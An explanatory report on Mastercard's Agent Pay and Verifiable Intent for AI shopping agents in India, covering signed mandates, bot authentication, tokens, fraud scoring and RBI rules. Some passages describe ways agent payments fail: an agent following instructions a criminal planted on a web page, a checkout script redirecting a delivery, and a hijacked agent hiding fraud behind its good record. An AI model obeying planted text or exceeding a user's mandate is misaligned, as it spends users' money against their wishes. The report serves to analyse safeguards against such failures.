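A passkey shows that the user approved something, but it doesn't give the merchant and the bank a shared record of what the user approved. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to provide that record. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced it on 5 March 2026, 16 days after the New Delhi demonstration. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, wrote that the company would build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months", so the February purchases are not evidence that Verifiable Intent works.

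Mastercard's specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is an early draft (version 0.1). It defines a chain of up to three signed documents, called layers. A confirmed purchase needs two layers, and a purchase under a mandate needs all three.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider, which vouches for the user and card | User's email address, last four card digits, card network, public key of the user's device | About a year |
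| 2, for a confirmed purchase | The user's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, for a purchase under a mandate | The user's device | Limits on the basket and payment, public key of the agent | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, for a purchase under a mandate | The agent | The final payment and the final basket, in separate documents | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the key needed to check the next one. For the user who wants the headphones if the price drops below 1,800 rupees, the user's device signs a mandate with that ceiling, a list of approved shops and the agent's public key. A week later the agent finds a pair for 1,750 rupees and signs the final order. A verifier first checks the credential provider's signature on layer 1 and finds the device's key there. The verifier uses that key to confirm that the device signed the mandate, then uses the agent's key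 in the mandate to confirm that the right agent signed the order.

An agent that tried to pay 2,500 rupees could sign the order, but the price would contradict the mandate, and the agent cannot change the mandate without the private key on the user's device. Another program that stole the mandate could not use it, because it could not sign as the authorised agent.

The payment details and the basket are in separate documents so that each party sees only what it needs. The card network receives the payment details, and the merchant receives the basket. The documents are linked by a hash, a short string computed from the merchant's signed description of the order. Even a small change to the order produces a different hash, so the network can check that a payment belongs to a particular order without learning what the user bought. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the same kind of link.

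Selective disclosure gives users further privacy by letting the holder show a merchant one field and keep the others hidden. Roughly, the signature covers a hash of each field that can be hidden, rather than the field itself. The merchant can hash the field it is shown to confirm that nobody has altered it.

Mastercard distinguishes limits that a computer can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which serve only as information. So if the user asked for black headphones and the agent bought white ones, the signed mandate could help the user prove the mistake, but it would not necessarily stop the payment. The user can avoid some of these mistakes by listing the exact items the agent may buy, but the agent then has less freedom to look for a better deal. The specification leaves card enrolment and dispute handling to other systems.

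### Which degrees of delegation this supports

An agent that only recommends products needs none of these permissions.

The system best suits purchases that the user confirms. Mastercard's intent records have an "immediate" setting for them, and the user can approve the finished basket with a passkey. In the corresponding mode of Verifiable Intent, the agent isn't authorized to choose anything after the user signs and only forwards the approved order.

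For purchases under a mandate, intent records have a "deferred" setting and Verifiable Intent has an autonomous mode. Basis Theory's older system allowed something similar. In its example, a user approves up to 500 dollars for a trip to Europe, and the agent supplies the merchant and the products only when it is ready to pay. The newer system requires the user to approve a particular merchant in advance, which rules out an agent that searches across shops for the lowest price.

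Use of mandates seems to lag well behind the technical designs. According to Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, an agent waiting for a price drop currently has to notify the user, who then returns to complete the purchase. Purchases without human confirmation remain limited. Mastercard also suggests that merchants ask for explicit confirmation of expensive deferred orders, even when the user has authorised them in advance.

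In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, which goes further than any of these shopping arrangements. It is meant for software systems that pay each other very small amounts in the background, so quickly and often that it would be impractical for a person to confirm each one.

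## How the merchant and the bank recognise and approve an agent's purchase

Once an agent has its token, it can try to buy something. In an invented example, Asha, who has an Axis Bank Mastercard, asks her AI agent to restock her kitchen from Instamart for no more than 800 rupees. Mastercard has registered the agent and stored the limit in an intent, the structured record of her request, which she has approved with a passkey. The agent chooses rice for 410 rupees, lentils for 150 and milk for 56. Delivery costs 24 rupees, so the total is 640.

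The example assumes that Instamart accepts Agent Pay through a direct connection, which its owner Swiggy has not announced, and that Indian rules let the bank rely on Asha's earlier approval. The order would then go roughly like this:

| Step | Message | Main check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends Instamart a signed request for its rice listings | Instamart checks the signature against the agent's public key | Mastercard documents it |
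| 2 | The agent fills a basket and Instamart returns a total of 640 rupees | Instamart checks stock and delivery options | Mastercard documents the basket and total; the checks are inferred |
| 3 | The agent sends the order, the intent, the token and a one-time cryptogram | Instamart compares 640 rupees with the 800-rupee limit | Mastercard documents it |
| 4 | Instamart sends the payment request to its aggregator, which forwards it through the acquirer to Mastercard | The aggregator runs its usual fraud checks | Inferred from ordinary card payments |
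| 5 | Mastercard replaces the token with Asha's card number | Mastercard checks that the token and cryptogram are valid | Mastercard documents the replacement; the checks are inferred |
| 6 | Mastercard sends the request to Axis Bank, marked as coming from an agent | Axis Bank checks Asha's credit and the risk of fraud | Mastercard documents the marking; the bank's checks are inferred |
| 7 | Axis Bank's approval returns along the same route | Instamart confirms the order | Inferred from ordinary card payments |

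### Telling a registered agent from a bot

Many websites identify automated visitors by their internet address or by the name their browser software reports, but neither method works well for shopping agents. Mastercard notes that agents run on cloud servers whose addresses change often, and any program can report the name of an ordinary browser. CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to keep out bots, also keep out legitimate agents.

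Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, introduced Mastercard's alternative, the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework, on 14 October 2025. It uses Web Bot Auth, a method of signing web requests that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working to standardise. When Asha's agent asks Instamart for rice, it attaches:

- the location of the directory that holds its public key, and an identifier for the key;
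- the times at which the signature was created and will expire;
- a nonce, which is a value the agent uses only once;
- a tag showing that the agent takes part in Agent Pay;
- the signature, which the agent makes with its private key.

A merchant can check all this itself or leave it to a company that already filters its web traffic, such as Cloudflare. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare fetches the public key, confirms that the signature has not expired, looks for the nonce among those it has seen recently, and verifies the signature. If a criminal copied the agent's request and sent it again a minute later, Cloudflare would detect the repeated nonce.

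The published instructions still contain inconsistencies. Mastercard tells merchants to block any signature that is valid for more than eight minutes, but the signature in its own example is valid for an hour. Its sample code also accepts the tags used by Visa's agents and rejects the one used by Mastercard's, so a merchant that copied the code unchanged would turn away the agents this method is supposed to let in.

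Cloudflare also plans a ready-made rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. This would save merchants work, but the card networks would then make much of the decision about which agents to admit. Merchants don't have to accept that arrangement. Mastercard cites a March 2026 ruling by a US federal court, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, that a user's consent does not give an agent permission to use a merchant's site.

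### What the signature covers

In Mastercard's example, the agent signs the shop's domain name and the path of the page, along with the times, nonce and tag. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with a registered private key recently asked for this page on this site. The signature doesn't cover the basket, the price or the delivery address, which are in the body of the request.

Ordinary web encryption protects those details on the way to the shop, but a malicious script on a checkout page could still alter what the agent has typed. Mastercard partly addresses this with a second signed object. The agent hashes the card number (here the token), expiry date and security code, and signs the hash with the same private key and nonce. The merchant hashes the details it received in the form and should decline the payment if the two hashes differ.

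That hash doesn't include the delivery address, so a script that redirected Asha's groceries to another flat would pass the check, although comparing the order with her intent might expose the change.

The agent can also send a signed identity token, which lets the shop recognise the customer and apply any loyalty discounts. Without the token, the shop would see an anonymous visitor.

None of these signatures shows why the agent made a request. A signature is just as valid if the agent misread Asha's instructions or followed text that a criminal planted on a web page.

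### Reaching the catalogue and basket

An agent can shop on an ordinary website by reading the page's code, interpreting screenshots, or using the labels meant for screen readers. Many agents combine these methods but still have trouble with pages designed for people.

Agents often struggle to select a payment option or fill in fields on websites designed for people, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI agents go shopping, Cashfree wants to link intent and payments* (6 November 2026). Cashfree Payments, one of the four aggregators in the New Delhi demonstration, is trying to fix this last part of the process with Checkout for Agents, which adapts the payment process for AI agents.

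Cashfree sells the remedy, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way, but other evidence supports its description. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that tests by QAwerk found checkouts, product data and refunds unready for agents. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes how Stripe, a payments company, has been redesigning its checkout for agents that use a browser. Cashfree's involvement in the February demonstration evidently did not solve the problem for ordinary Indian checkouts.

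Cashfree followed this on 24 November with an invite-only prepaid wallet for AI assistants. The wallet pays household bills such as electricity and broadband, so it would not help with Asha's order yet. Makhana Mornings' *Cashfree’s AI bill payments* (2026) lists groceries among its future uses.

An agent can also reach a merchant through a connection built for software. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, lets a business offer an AI assistant a set of tools, each with defined inputs and outputs. An agent can call a search tool with the word "rice" and a maximum price, and get back a list of products and prices. It doesn't have to find the search box or work out which number on the page is the price.

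Swiggy has opened MCP connections for restaurant meals, table bookings and Instamart, where agents can search more than 40,000 products. Users can connect ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another agent. The agent can compare products, fill a basket, apply coupons, look up the delivery address, place the order and track it. This is almost everything Asha's agent needs to do. However, Swiggy's announcement does not explain how the customer pays, and it does not mention Mastercard or signed requests.

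*India's Swiggy enables ordering via AI assistants* (Ellichipuram, 2026) reported the launch on 28 January, about three weeks before the New Delhi demonstration. At least one of the named merchants therefore had a working connection by then, which complicates Parameter's account that Mastercard simulated the merchants because India lacked a complete set of connections between agents and shops. The missing part may have been payment, or Parameter may have been describing an earlier test.

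Swiggy later announced a programme that, according to Amazon's *Swiggy to launch Builders Club*, gives approved outside developers more than 18 tools across the three services. Swiggy can therefore choose its partners in the programme, but its approval is separate from any certification of their agents by Mastercard.

The food delivery company Zomato is a useful comparison because its payment method is public. Anthropic's *Zomato*, a directory page for Claude users, lists tools for creating a basket and checking out, and says that customers pay with QR codes. Claude can prepare a meal order, but a person apparently still has to scan the code and pay.

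Merchants may not adopt even a good connection. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 and discontinued it in March 2026. Mastercard reports that only about a dozen merchants had joined, partly because they found it hard to keep prices and stock up to date. Most users also preferred to pay at a shop they knew. ChatGPT now helps people choose products, then sends them to the merchant's own site or app to pay.

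### From the aggregator to the bank

After Instamart accepts the basket, its aggregator receives a payment request for 640 rupees with the token, its expiry date and the one-time cryptogram. An ordinary checkout form has no field for a cryptogram, so the agent instead enters what Fourez calls a Dynamic Token Verification Code, which fits the standard card fields. Either way, the aggregator can process the payment much like any other, and forwards it through the acquirer to Mastercard.

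Mastercard describes the next step, exchanging the token for the real card details, in two slightly different ways. It first tells merchants that their payment processor makes the exchange, then that it happens at the network before the request reaches the issuer. The second is more plausible for Asha's order, since tokens protect card numbers best when the aggregator never receives them. Mastercard would look up the token, check the cryptogram, and pass her card number to Axis Bank.

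The bank also needs to know that an agent is paying. The agentic token is the basic signal, because Mastercard issued it for that agent. Mastercard says agent payments also carry data that identifies the certified agent, though its guide for merchants does not name the field in the payment message that holds this data. Digital Commerce 360 similarly reports that the transaction carries the agent's identity and authorisation data.

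It is less certain how much Axis Bank would learn about Asha's instructions. Mastercard says issuers can compare a payment with the registered intent, which would let the bank see the 800-rupee limit. But it also says card networks are still building the systems that share this information. An issuer without access to those systems would know that an agent made a 640-rupee payment to a grocery service, but not what Asha had asked for.

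Another complication is 3-D Secure, the system that normally connects an online checkout with the issuer's identity check. Indian cardholders typically see it as a page that asks for an OTP, which an agent generally can't complete. Mastercard therefore advises merchants to skip the check for verified agents, or to expect it to fail and not treat the failure as a sign of fraud. The agent's platform is supposed to have authenticated the user already, for instance with a passkey. This advice is for merchants in general, and an Indian issuer would still have to meet the two-factor requirement.

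A newer version of 3-D Secure may help by letting the issuer send a notification to the cardholder's banking app, where they can approve the payment without visiting the checkout. Asha would have to respond, so this works better for purchases she confirms herself than for ones her agent makes while she is asleep.

### How the bank decides

Axis Bank would presumably begin with the checks it runs on any card payment. It could also set special rules for agents, such as a lower limit per purchase, but neither Axis Bank nor RBL Bank has published any.

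Mastercard's Decision Intelligence system helps issuers judge the risk of fraud. Mastercard's Nitendra Rajput told Panda that the system compares a payment with the customer's past behaviour and with that of similar customers. It uses recurrent neural networks, which are AI models that process events in order and update a running summary after each one. Such a model can estimate how well the next payment fits a customer's history, such as evening grocery orders and monthly phone bills. Rajput's example of an unusual payment was a gambling payment at 11 in the morning by someone with no such habit.

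Rajput says Decision Intelligence also analyses connections across the network. These connections can expose fraud rings and synthetic identities, which are invented customers that criminals often assemble from real and false details, even when each payment looks normal. For instance, dozens of new cards might share a few details and pay the same obscure shop.

Asha's order would probably look safe on both counts, because it is small and she already buys groceries with this card. But Rajput was describing the system in general, and Panda's article gives no figures on how accurately the system scores purchases by agents.

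### When software sets the timing

Suppose Asha normally orders groceries at about seven in the evening, but her agent finds a discount on rice and places the order at 3:10 in the morning. The hour would be mildly suspicious for a human shopper but means very little for an agent.

Other clues become weaker. *Mastercard rebuilds fraud logic for agentic AI payments*, a commentary by the consultancy Renascence, points out that an agent doesn't hesitate or browse as a person does, and that its device doesn't look like a person's.

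If 50,000 people use the same shopping agent, their orders may all come from a small group of servers. A system that analyses connections between orders might wrongly flag this as a fraud ring if it was trained on human shoppers. A change to the agent's AI model could also alter how it buys for all 50,000 customers overnight. A system that scores each payment against the card's history would then rate thousands of payments as unusual at once.

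Behavioural scoring would still be useful, because the amount, the shop and the customer's normal spending still matter. A request for 40,000 rupees of gift cards would be odd whether Asha or her agent made it. An agent may even be easier to predict than a person if it restocks the same kitchen every Friday. But a criminal who takes control of that agent would benefit from its good record, and could avoid detection by placing small orders at the usual time.

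The bank could replace some of the lost clues with information about the agent. Eco, a vendor, writes that Decision Intelligence now considers the agent's identity, the origin of its session and how recently the user gave consent. These would be sensible measures. For example, a limit that Asha approved an hour ago is better evidence than one she approved last month. However, Eco is describing another company's product, and Rajput did not mention these measures in his interview with Panda.

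TechInformed's *Mastercard builds a payments AI model* reports that Mastercard is training a new model on billions of anonymised transactions, which it intends to use for fraud prevention, among other things. People presumably made nearly all of those purchases themselves. Mastercard says only one in ten consumers is willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously, so examples of such purchases may stay scarce for a while. Until there are more, it will be hard to tell an unusual agent from a fraudulent one.

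### Three ways the order could fail

Suppose Asha uses OpenClaw, an agent that runs on her own computer and isn't registered with Mastercard. Its request to Instamart has no Agent Pay signature. Mastercard advises merchants to let such agents browse freely and to add safeguards at checkout, such as an account login, a text message to the customer, a purchase limit or 3-D Secure.

Asha could therefore still get her groceries, but the agent would have no agentic token, so she would have to pay with her card in the ordinary way and enter the OTP herself. Axis Bank would have no reliable sign that an agent was involved, and Instamart might not notice either if the agent used its website. Currency Research's *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that some agents fill in the customer's payment details, and that merchants may not recognise these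 purchases as agentic.

Mastercard recommends that the merchant respond more harshly to an agent that pretends to be registered, by blocking its request. An impostor could copy the identifier of a real agent's key, but it could not produce a valid signature without the private key.

**A basket over the limit.** Suppose the registered agent finds the 410-rupee rice sold out and chooses a premium brand for 590 rupees. The total rises to 820 rupees, 20 over Asha's limit. Under Mastercard's guidance for direct connections, Instamart must reject the order and can return an error identifying the problem. The payment request never reaches the aggregator. The agent could remove the milk to bring the total to 764 rupees, or ask Asha to approve a higher limit. Even at 764 rupees, Instamart should flag the order for review if her intent specified the cheaper rice.

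Mastercard's testing guide, *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, lists the rejection of such requests among the tests merchants should run before they accept agents. At an ordinary web checkout, where the comparison is optional, the 820-rupee order could go through to payment. Mastercard can restrict a token by amount, so the network might stop the payment. If the token had no such restriction and Axis Bank could not see the intent, the bank might well approve the payment, because 820 rupees for groceries is not suspicious in itself.

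In the last case, Asha no longer trusts the agent and has cancelled its token, but the agent still tries to place the 640-rupee order. The agent is still in Mastercard's registry, so its signature is valid and Instamart accepts the agent. The basket is also within the limit. If Mastercard has cancelled the intent as well, Instamart should notice, because merchants using a direct connection must check that an intent is still active. Otherwise the payment request would reach Mastercard, which would decline it because the token is inactive, probably without asking Axis Bank.

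This last part is an inference from how network tokens generally work. If Asha cancelled the token a minute after Axis Bank approved the order, she would prevent the next purchase but not this one. To stop this one, she would have to cancel the order with Instamart, and she would have little time because Instamart says it delivers in ten minutes.

### Payments between machines

Asha's order is a single purchase from a shop that also serves people. With Agent Pay for Machines, the June 2026 service for tiny payments between software systems, one request can lead to several purchases. In an example from Mastercard (2026), someone opening a flower shop asks an agent to build a website within a set budget, and the agent buys the domain name, hosting and images from different providers.

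An organisation sets the spending rules in advance, and the system enforces them on each payment. Payments can go through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Mastercard followed the announcement in October with a demonstration titled *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* The original Agent Pay is more relevant to Indian shoppers because it covers purchases like a 640-rupee grocery order.

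## Indian payment rules and the launch of Agent Pay

Asha's grocery order works only if Indian rules let Axis Bank rely on her earlier approval. They probably do if she approved the finished basket a minute before the agent paid, but this is doubtful if she only approved a spending limit several days before. The RBI does not seem to have published any rules for card payments by AI agents, so Mastercard and its partner banks have to fit these payments into existing rules on tokens, authentication, recurring payments and data storage.

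### Tokens instead of stored card numbers

Indian online shops used to keep customers' card numbers so that returning customers didn't have to retype them. A data breach at one shop could expose thousands of cards. In March 2020, RBI told merchants to stop storing the numbers, then postponed the deadline several times while the industry built a replacement. Since October 2022, only the issuer and the card network may keep the full number. Other companies in the payment chain may keep the last four digits and the issuer's name to track payments.

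Tokens replaced stored card numbers. Visa told a Mumbai conference in March 2026 that all Indian e-commerce card payments now use tokens, according to *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026), a summary by the event's organiser, the Merchant Payments Alliance of India (MPAI).

A saved-card token works at only one merchant, while a device token works at many. An agentic token does not match either kind exactly, because it belongs to an agent, which may run in a distant data centre and buy from any number of merchants.

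Mastercard could issue a separate token for each pair of agent and merchant. But the customer has to authenticate when creating a saved-card token, so the agent could not use a new shop without the customer's help. A December 2023 circular, listed in the Reserve Bank of India's *RTGS Notification*, lets customers create these tokens for several merchants at once through the bank that issued the card, so Asha could approve Instamart and Tira in one sitting. This would help much less if her agent were searching the whole web for cheap headphones.

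The alternative is to keep the token on the user's phone and have the agent send the phone a request for each payment. Visa's P Rajagopal told the Mumbai conference that device tokens combined with passkeys were the near-term solution for Indian cards. Biometric Update describes the New Delhi purchases as tokenised, which could mean Mastercard used either arrangement.

The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 directions on authentication also require a company that offers tokenisation to open it to all apps and token requesters in the same operating environment, such as a phone's operating system. Mastercard might therefore struggle to reserve agentic tokens for a few AI companies, but it could probably require agents to pass a certification test that is open to any agent.

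### Two factors for each payment

Banks and other payment companies had to comply with these directions by 1 April 2026, six weeks after the New Delhi demonstration, though the two-factor requirement is much older. Permitted factors include PINs, OTPs, software tokens, and biometrics checked by either the phone or Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

Companies must make the proof of one factor unique to each transaction. They must also keep the two factors independent, so that stealing one does not weaken the other.

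A passkey seems to meet these conditions, since it combines the phone with a fingerprint or PIN and produces a new signature for each approval. The case is weakest on independence, because someone who learns a phone's PIN and then steals the phone has both factors. But RBI explicitly accepts biometrics checked by the device, so it evidently allows both factors on one phone. Visa told the Mumbai conference that passkeys comply with the directions. It has an interest in saying so because it sells a passkey service, but the text of the directions supports the claim.

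Banks also have reasons unrelated to agents to adopt passkeys. Visa said passkeys cut checkout without a saved card from about two minutes to 15–20 seconds. A panel at the same conference estimated that device tokens and passkeys could raise the share of card payments that succeed from about 80% to 92%. If banks adopt passkeys for these reasons, many cardholders will have what they need for Agent Pay before they use a shopping agent.

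Issuers may add extra checks to risky payments, and RBI suggests using DigiLocker, the government's digital document service, to notify customers and have them confirm. A bank that regarded all agents as risky could therefore ask Asha to approve her groceries a second time. No rule requires this, and doing it for every 640-rupee order would remove most of the convenience of using an agent.

The directions list six exemptions from the two-factor rule:

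- small contactless card payments;
- recurring payments after the first;
- certain prepaid instruments, such as gift cards and transit cards;
- electronic road tolls;
- small offline payments;
- travel bookings with corporate cards.

None of them covers a one-off purchase by an AI agent from an online shop.

RBI also repealed a 2016 circular that had relaxed the second-factor requirement for online card payments of up to 2,000 rupees when customers used a card network's authentication service. Asha's groceries and the 1,800-rupee headphones would both have been under that limit. RBI wrote the circular for people at a checkout, so the repeal isn't evidence that RBI opposes purchases by agents. A similar limit would still be one of the simpler ways to let agents make small purchases.

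The two-factor rule does not apply when the merchant's acquirer is overseas. Since 1 October 2026, issuers have had to be able to validate one-off online payments through overseas acquirers, but only if the overseas merchant or acquirer asks for authentication. They must also have a risk-based process for all online payments through overseas acquirers. An agent could therefore face a lighter requirement at a shop in Singapore than at Swiggy. The location of the AI model does not affect this rule.

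### Applying the rules to the three degrees of delegation

An agent that only recommends a product raises no difficulty under the payment rules, because the user pays in the ordinary way.

A confirmed purchase also fits RBI's rules well. Asha sees the basket and the total of 640 rupees, then touches the fingerprint sensor. This supplies two factors, and the signature applies only to this payment. RBI defines authentication in terms of the customer who originates the payment instruction, and Asha arguably originates this one, since the agent cannot pay until she approves. Mastercard's servers check the passkey, but the issuing bank must still make sure the method is robust before using it.

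A purchase under a mandate is much harder to fit within the directions. Suppose a user signs a mandate on Monday for headphones under 1,800 rupees, and the agent pays on Thursday while the user is asleep. Mastercard could argue that the user supplied both factors on Monday and that the agent merely carried out the instruction. The directions set no maximum time between authentication and payment, which supports this argument.

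The uniqueness requirement makes it less likely to qualify. On Monday there was no transaction yet, only a price ceiling and perhaps a list of shops. A mandate for exactly one purchase might still qualify, because no one could use its signature for a second payment. A monthly grocery budget probably would not, because one signature would cover several payments.

The exemption for recurring payments is further evidence against Mastercard's argument, because subscriptions would not need one if a customer's first authentication automatically covered later payments.

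The agent also could not easily supply the factors itself. It holds a private key, which somewhat resembles the software tokens on RBI's list, but RBI requires the credential to be the customer's, and this key identifies the agent. If the user gave the agent two of their own credentials, anyone who took control of the agent would have both, and the factors would no longer be independent.

So to approve the Thursday purchase, a bank would have to either interpret the directions leniently or get a new exemption. A cautious bank would probably ask the RBI first.

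### How far the comparison with subscriptions works

Mastercard's Nitendra Rajput has compared agent payments with subscriptions, which Indian customers already pay without entering a new OTP each time. RBI restated the rules for these payments on 21 April 2026 in the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), which combines eight earlier documents and applies to cards, prepaid instruments and UPI. It calls the customer's permission an e-mandate. The process is as follows:

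1. The customer registers the e-mandate and confirms it with an additional authentication factor. The e-mandate has an expiry date and covers either a fixed or a variable amount. If the amount varies, the customer can set a maximum for each payment.
2. The customer authenticates the first payment. If it happens at registration, one check is enough for both.
3. At least 24 hours before each later payment, the issuer tells the customer the merchant's name, the amount, and the date and time. The customer can refuse that payment or cancel the whole e-mandate.
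4. The payment goes through without further authentication if it is no more than 15,000 rupees. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.
5. The issuer notifies the customer again after the payment.

Three purchases show how well this process suits an agent:

| | Music subscription | Asha's groceries every Friday | Headphones when the price falls |
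|---|---|---|---|
| Does the payment recur? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the customer know the merchant in advance? | Yes | Yes, Instamart | Perhaps not |
| Can the issuer announce the amount 24 hours ahead? | Yes | Only if the agent fixes the basket a day early | Only if the offer lasts a day |
| Is the payment within the 15,000-rupee limit? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main difficulty with the headphones is authentication rather than the amount. The customer has to authenticate the first payment under an e-mandate, and a one-off purchase is always a first payment. After finding the bargain on Thursday, the agent would have to wake the user to authenticate the payment, which would make it a confirmed purchase again.

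Asha's weekly groceries come much closer to fitting the rules. Her agent could choose the basket and Axis Bank could notify her on Thursday, and the payment could go through on Friday. But she would lose the ten-minute delivery that Instamart advertises, and if the price of rice changed overnight, the bank would presumably have to send a new notice and wait another day.

Payments under an e-mandate are also exempt from any other limits the customer has set, so a daily limit on Asha's card would not apply to an agent paying this way. She would have to rely on the maximum in the e-mandate itself. This is awkward for Mastercard, which promotes the programme partly for the control it gives users.

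The most useful precedent is probably FASTag, India's electronic toll tag. Drivers can have money added to it automatically, and RBI does not require the 24-hour notice for these top-ups. They typically happen when the balance runs low, so RBI already accepts some payments triggered by an event rather than a date. These top-ups carry little risk because the money goes into the customer's own toll balance, whereas an agent buying headphones can get the product, the seller and the price wrong.

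Rajput's comparison is therefore reasonable for bills and regular orders but poor for shopping around. Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, expects agents to catch on early for utility bills and subscription renewals, which he described as low in risk and high in friction, according to Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026). The existing rules also accommodate these payments best.

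### Payment data and the ban on new Mastercard customers

In April 2018, the RBI ordered payment companies to store the full details of every Indian payment only in India, and gave them six months to comply. A company may process a payment abroad, but it must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within a day. If one side of the payment is foreign, the company may also keep a copy abroad.

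RBI decided that Mastercard had not complied and, on 14 July 2021, barred it from adding new debit, credit or prepaid card customers in India from 22 July. Existing cards continued to work. RBI had imposed a similar ban on American Express and Diners Club a few months earlier. RBL Bank, later a partner in the New Delhi demonstration, issued its credit cards on Mastercard's network at the time and quickly signed an agreement with Visa. RBI lifted Mastercard's ban on 16 June 2022, saying that the company had complied satisfactorily.

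Given that history, Mastercard is unlikely to be lax about the storage rule. Rajput told Panda that the company understands India's data localisation principles and has built its agentic commerce on them.

A purchase by an agent creates records that an ordinary card payment does not, such as the intent with Asha's spending limit and shopping list. Mastercard would be wise to store these in India if they are sent with the payment, since they could then count as transaction details. It is less clear whether the storage rule covers her conversation with the agent, which an American AI company might store in the United States. The rule is aimed at payment systems and the firms that work for them, so the conversation probably falls outside it. This would be harder to argue if the AI company also handled payment credentials.

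### Consent given through software

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs what companies do with personal data. It does not determine whether a bank may take money from an account, so Asha could validly approve a payment without agreeing to everything the agent does with her shopping history. The Act also matters for an agent that only recommends products, because that agent may still collect a lot of information about her.

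Under the Act, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. The person must give it through a clear action, and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. These provisions take effect in May 2027, according to the timetable the government published in November 2025. RBI's directions already require card issuers to comply with the Act.

The Act allows people to give, review and withdraw consent in one place, through software platforms run by registered companies called consent managers. But the person still makes the decision, so registration as a consent manager would not obviously cover an AI agent that decides on its own to send Asha's address and dietary preferences to an unfamiliar shop.

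The instruction "Buy whatever I'm running out of" is fairly specific for a human assistant, but it gives little indication of which companies may receive which data. According to MPAI, one panel at the Mumbai conference concluded that the Act's drafters had people in mind rather than autonomous agents, and found no specific legal regime for the many small decisions an agent makes during a purchase. Indian law also does not define delegated consent, according to Parameter.

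A second panel suggested asking for the customer's consent at setup, then keeping a log of transactions and offering an easy way to revoke permission. Asha's setup screen could list Instamart, her address and her past grocery orders, and the agent could ask again before sharing anything with another shop. That would be sensible, but a broad permission at setup may not be specific enough for the Act.

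### Aggarwal's condition and RBI's response

Mastercard's Gautam Aggarwal said the speed of an Indian launch depended on the regulator. If the authorities treated payments by agents as an extension of existing methods such as tokens or passkeys, the rollout could be quick, according to Parameter. Otherwise it would take longer while they clarified the rules.

His condition is easier to meet when the user confirms a purchase with a passkey, because RBI would have to do little beyond settling which kind of token an agent may use. For a purchase under a mandate, treating the payment as an extension of passkeys would not be enough, because the user is absent when the agent pays.

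RBI had a good opportunity to address this at the Mumbai conference on 24 March 2026, five weeks after the demonstration. The theme was trust in agentic commerce, Mastercard and Juspay had speakers there, and RBI Executive Director P. Vasudevan gave the main lecture. But press reports of the lecture concern other uses of AI. Rediff's *RBI Leverages AI to Boost Digital Payments and Customer Experience* (2026) reports that he discussed using AI to handle complaints, for instance by detecting a failed UPI payment and trying to complete it before the customer complains. He also wanted different payment systems to work together. The article contains nothing about whether an agent may pay with a card.

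Vasudevan made one proposal that would help people who use agents. He wanted customers to see all their mandates in one place, whether they pay by UPI or credit card, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Combine view for all mandates in one place*. Customers created about 870 million mandates on UPI in February 2026. He was concerned with subscriptions, but someone with several shopping agents would have even more permissions to track.

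Three days after the lecture, RBI published its plans for payments up to December 2028. The Reserve Bank of India's *Payments Vision 2028* (2026) calls for an "AI-led, data-driven approach to payments" but does not mention AI agents that pay. Some of its proposals could still affect them:

- RBI will explore a more open card system with "smart tokenisation", which could make room for tokens that are not locked to one merchant.
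- It may regulate e-commerce marketplaces and other central platforms directly if they play a critical role in payments. An AI assistant through which millions of people shop could eventually fall into that category.
- It will consider letting small payment companies operate without its authorisation until they reach a certain size. A start-up testing agent payments might welcome this, but Mastercard is far too large to benefit.

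These are proposals to study rather than commitments. The April rules on recurring payments didn't create an exemption for agents either, but this is weak evidence of the RBI's attitude because the rules' main purpose was to combine older circulars.

RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. addressed the subject much more directly in a speech that RBI published on 7 December 2026. According to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), he asked whether a customer who has an AI assistant analyse monthly spending has also authorised it to buy something. He also asked how a bank could distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one that an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials but against their intentions.

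Swaminathan wanted banks to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and give customers ways to monitor, restrict or revoke its authority, but he did not oppose greater autonomy. Mastercard could reasonably reply that intents, restricted tokens and cancellation are meant to do this. But the matter that Aggarwal had wanted regulators to settle was still an open question for Swaminathan. He also said that consent and authentication change when technology starts to act for customers, which suggests he does not see agent payments as a simple extension of existing methods.

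RBI has not prohibited agent payments, and its officials sound interested in AI, but the confirmation Aggarwal hoped for had still not come almost ten months after the demonstration. NPCI has also been cautious. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported in September that NPCI had temporarily paused its AI protocol for UPI while it builds safeguards.

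### Whether Indian cardholders can use Agent Pay

There is no public sign that Mastercard had launched Agent Pay for ordinary Indian cardholders by early December 2026. Axis Bank, RBL Bank and the four named merchants are the only Indian issuers and merchants publicly linked to purchases by agents on Mastercard's network, all through the February demonstration. A private trial could be under way, but a public launch would normally come with an announcement telling cardholders how to enrol.

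When Mastercard announced its first live agent purchase in Malaysia, it called the earlier transactions in Australia, New Zealand and India "deployments". That word can give the impression that the Indian transactions were more than what AI News called a controlled demonstration.

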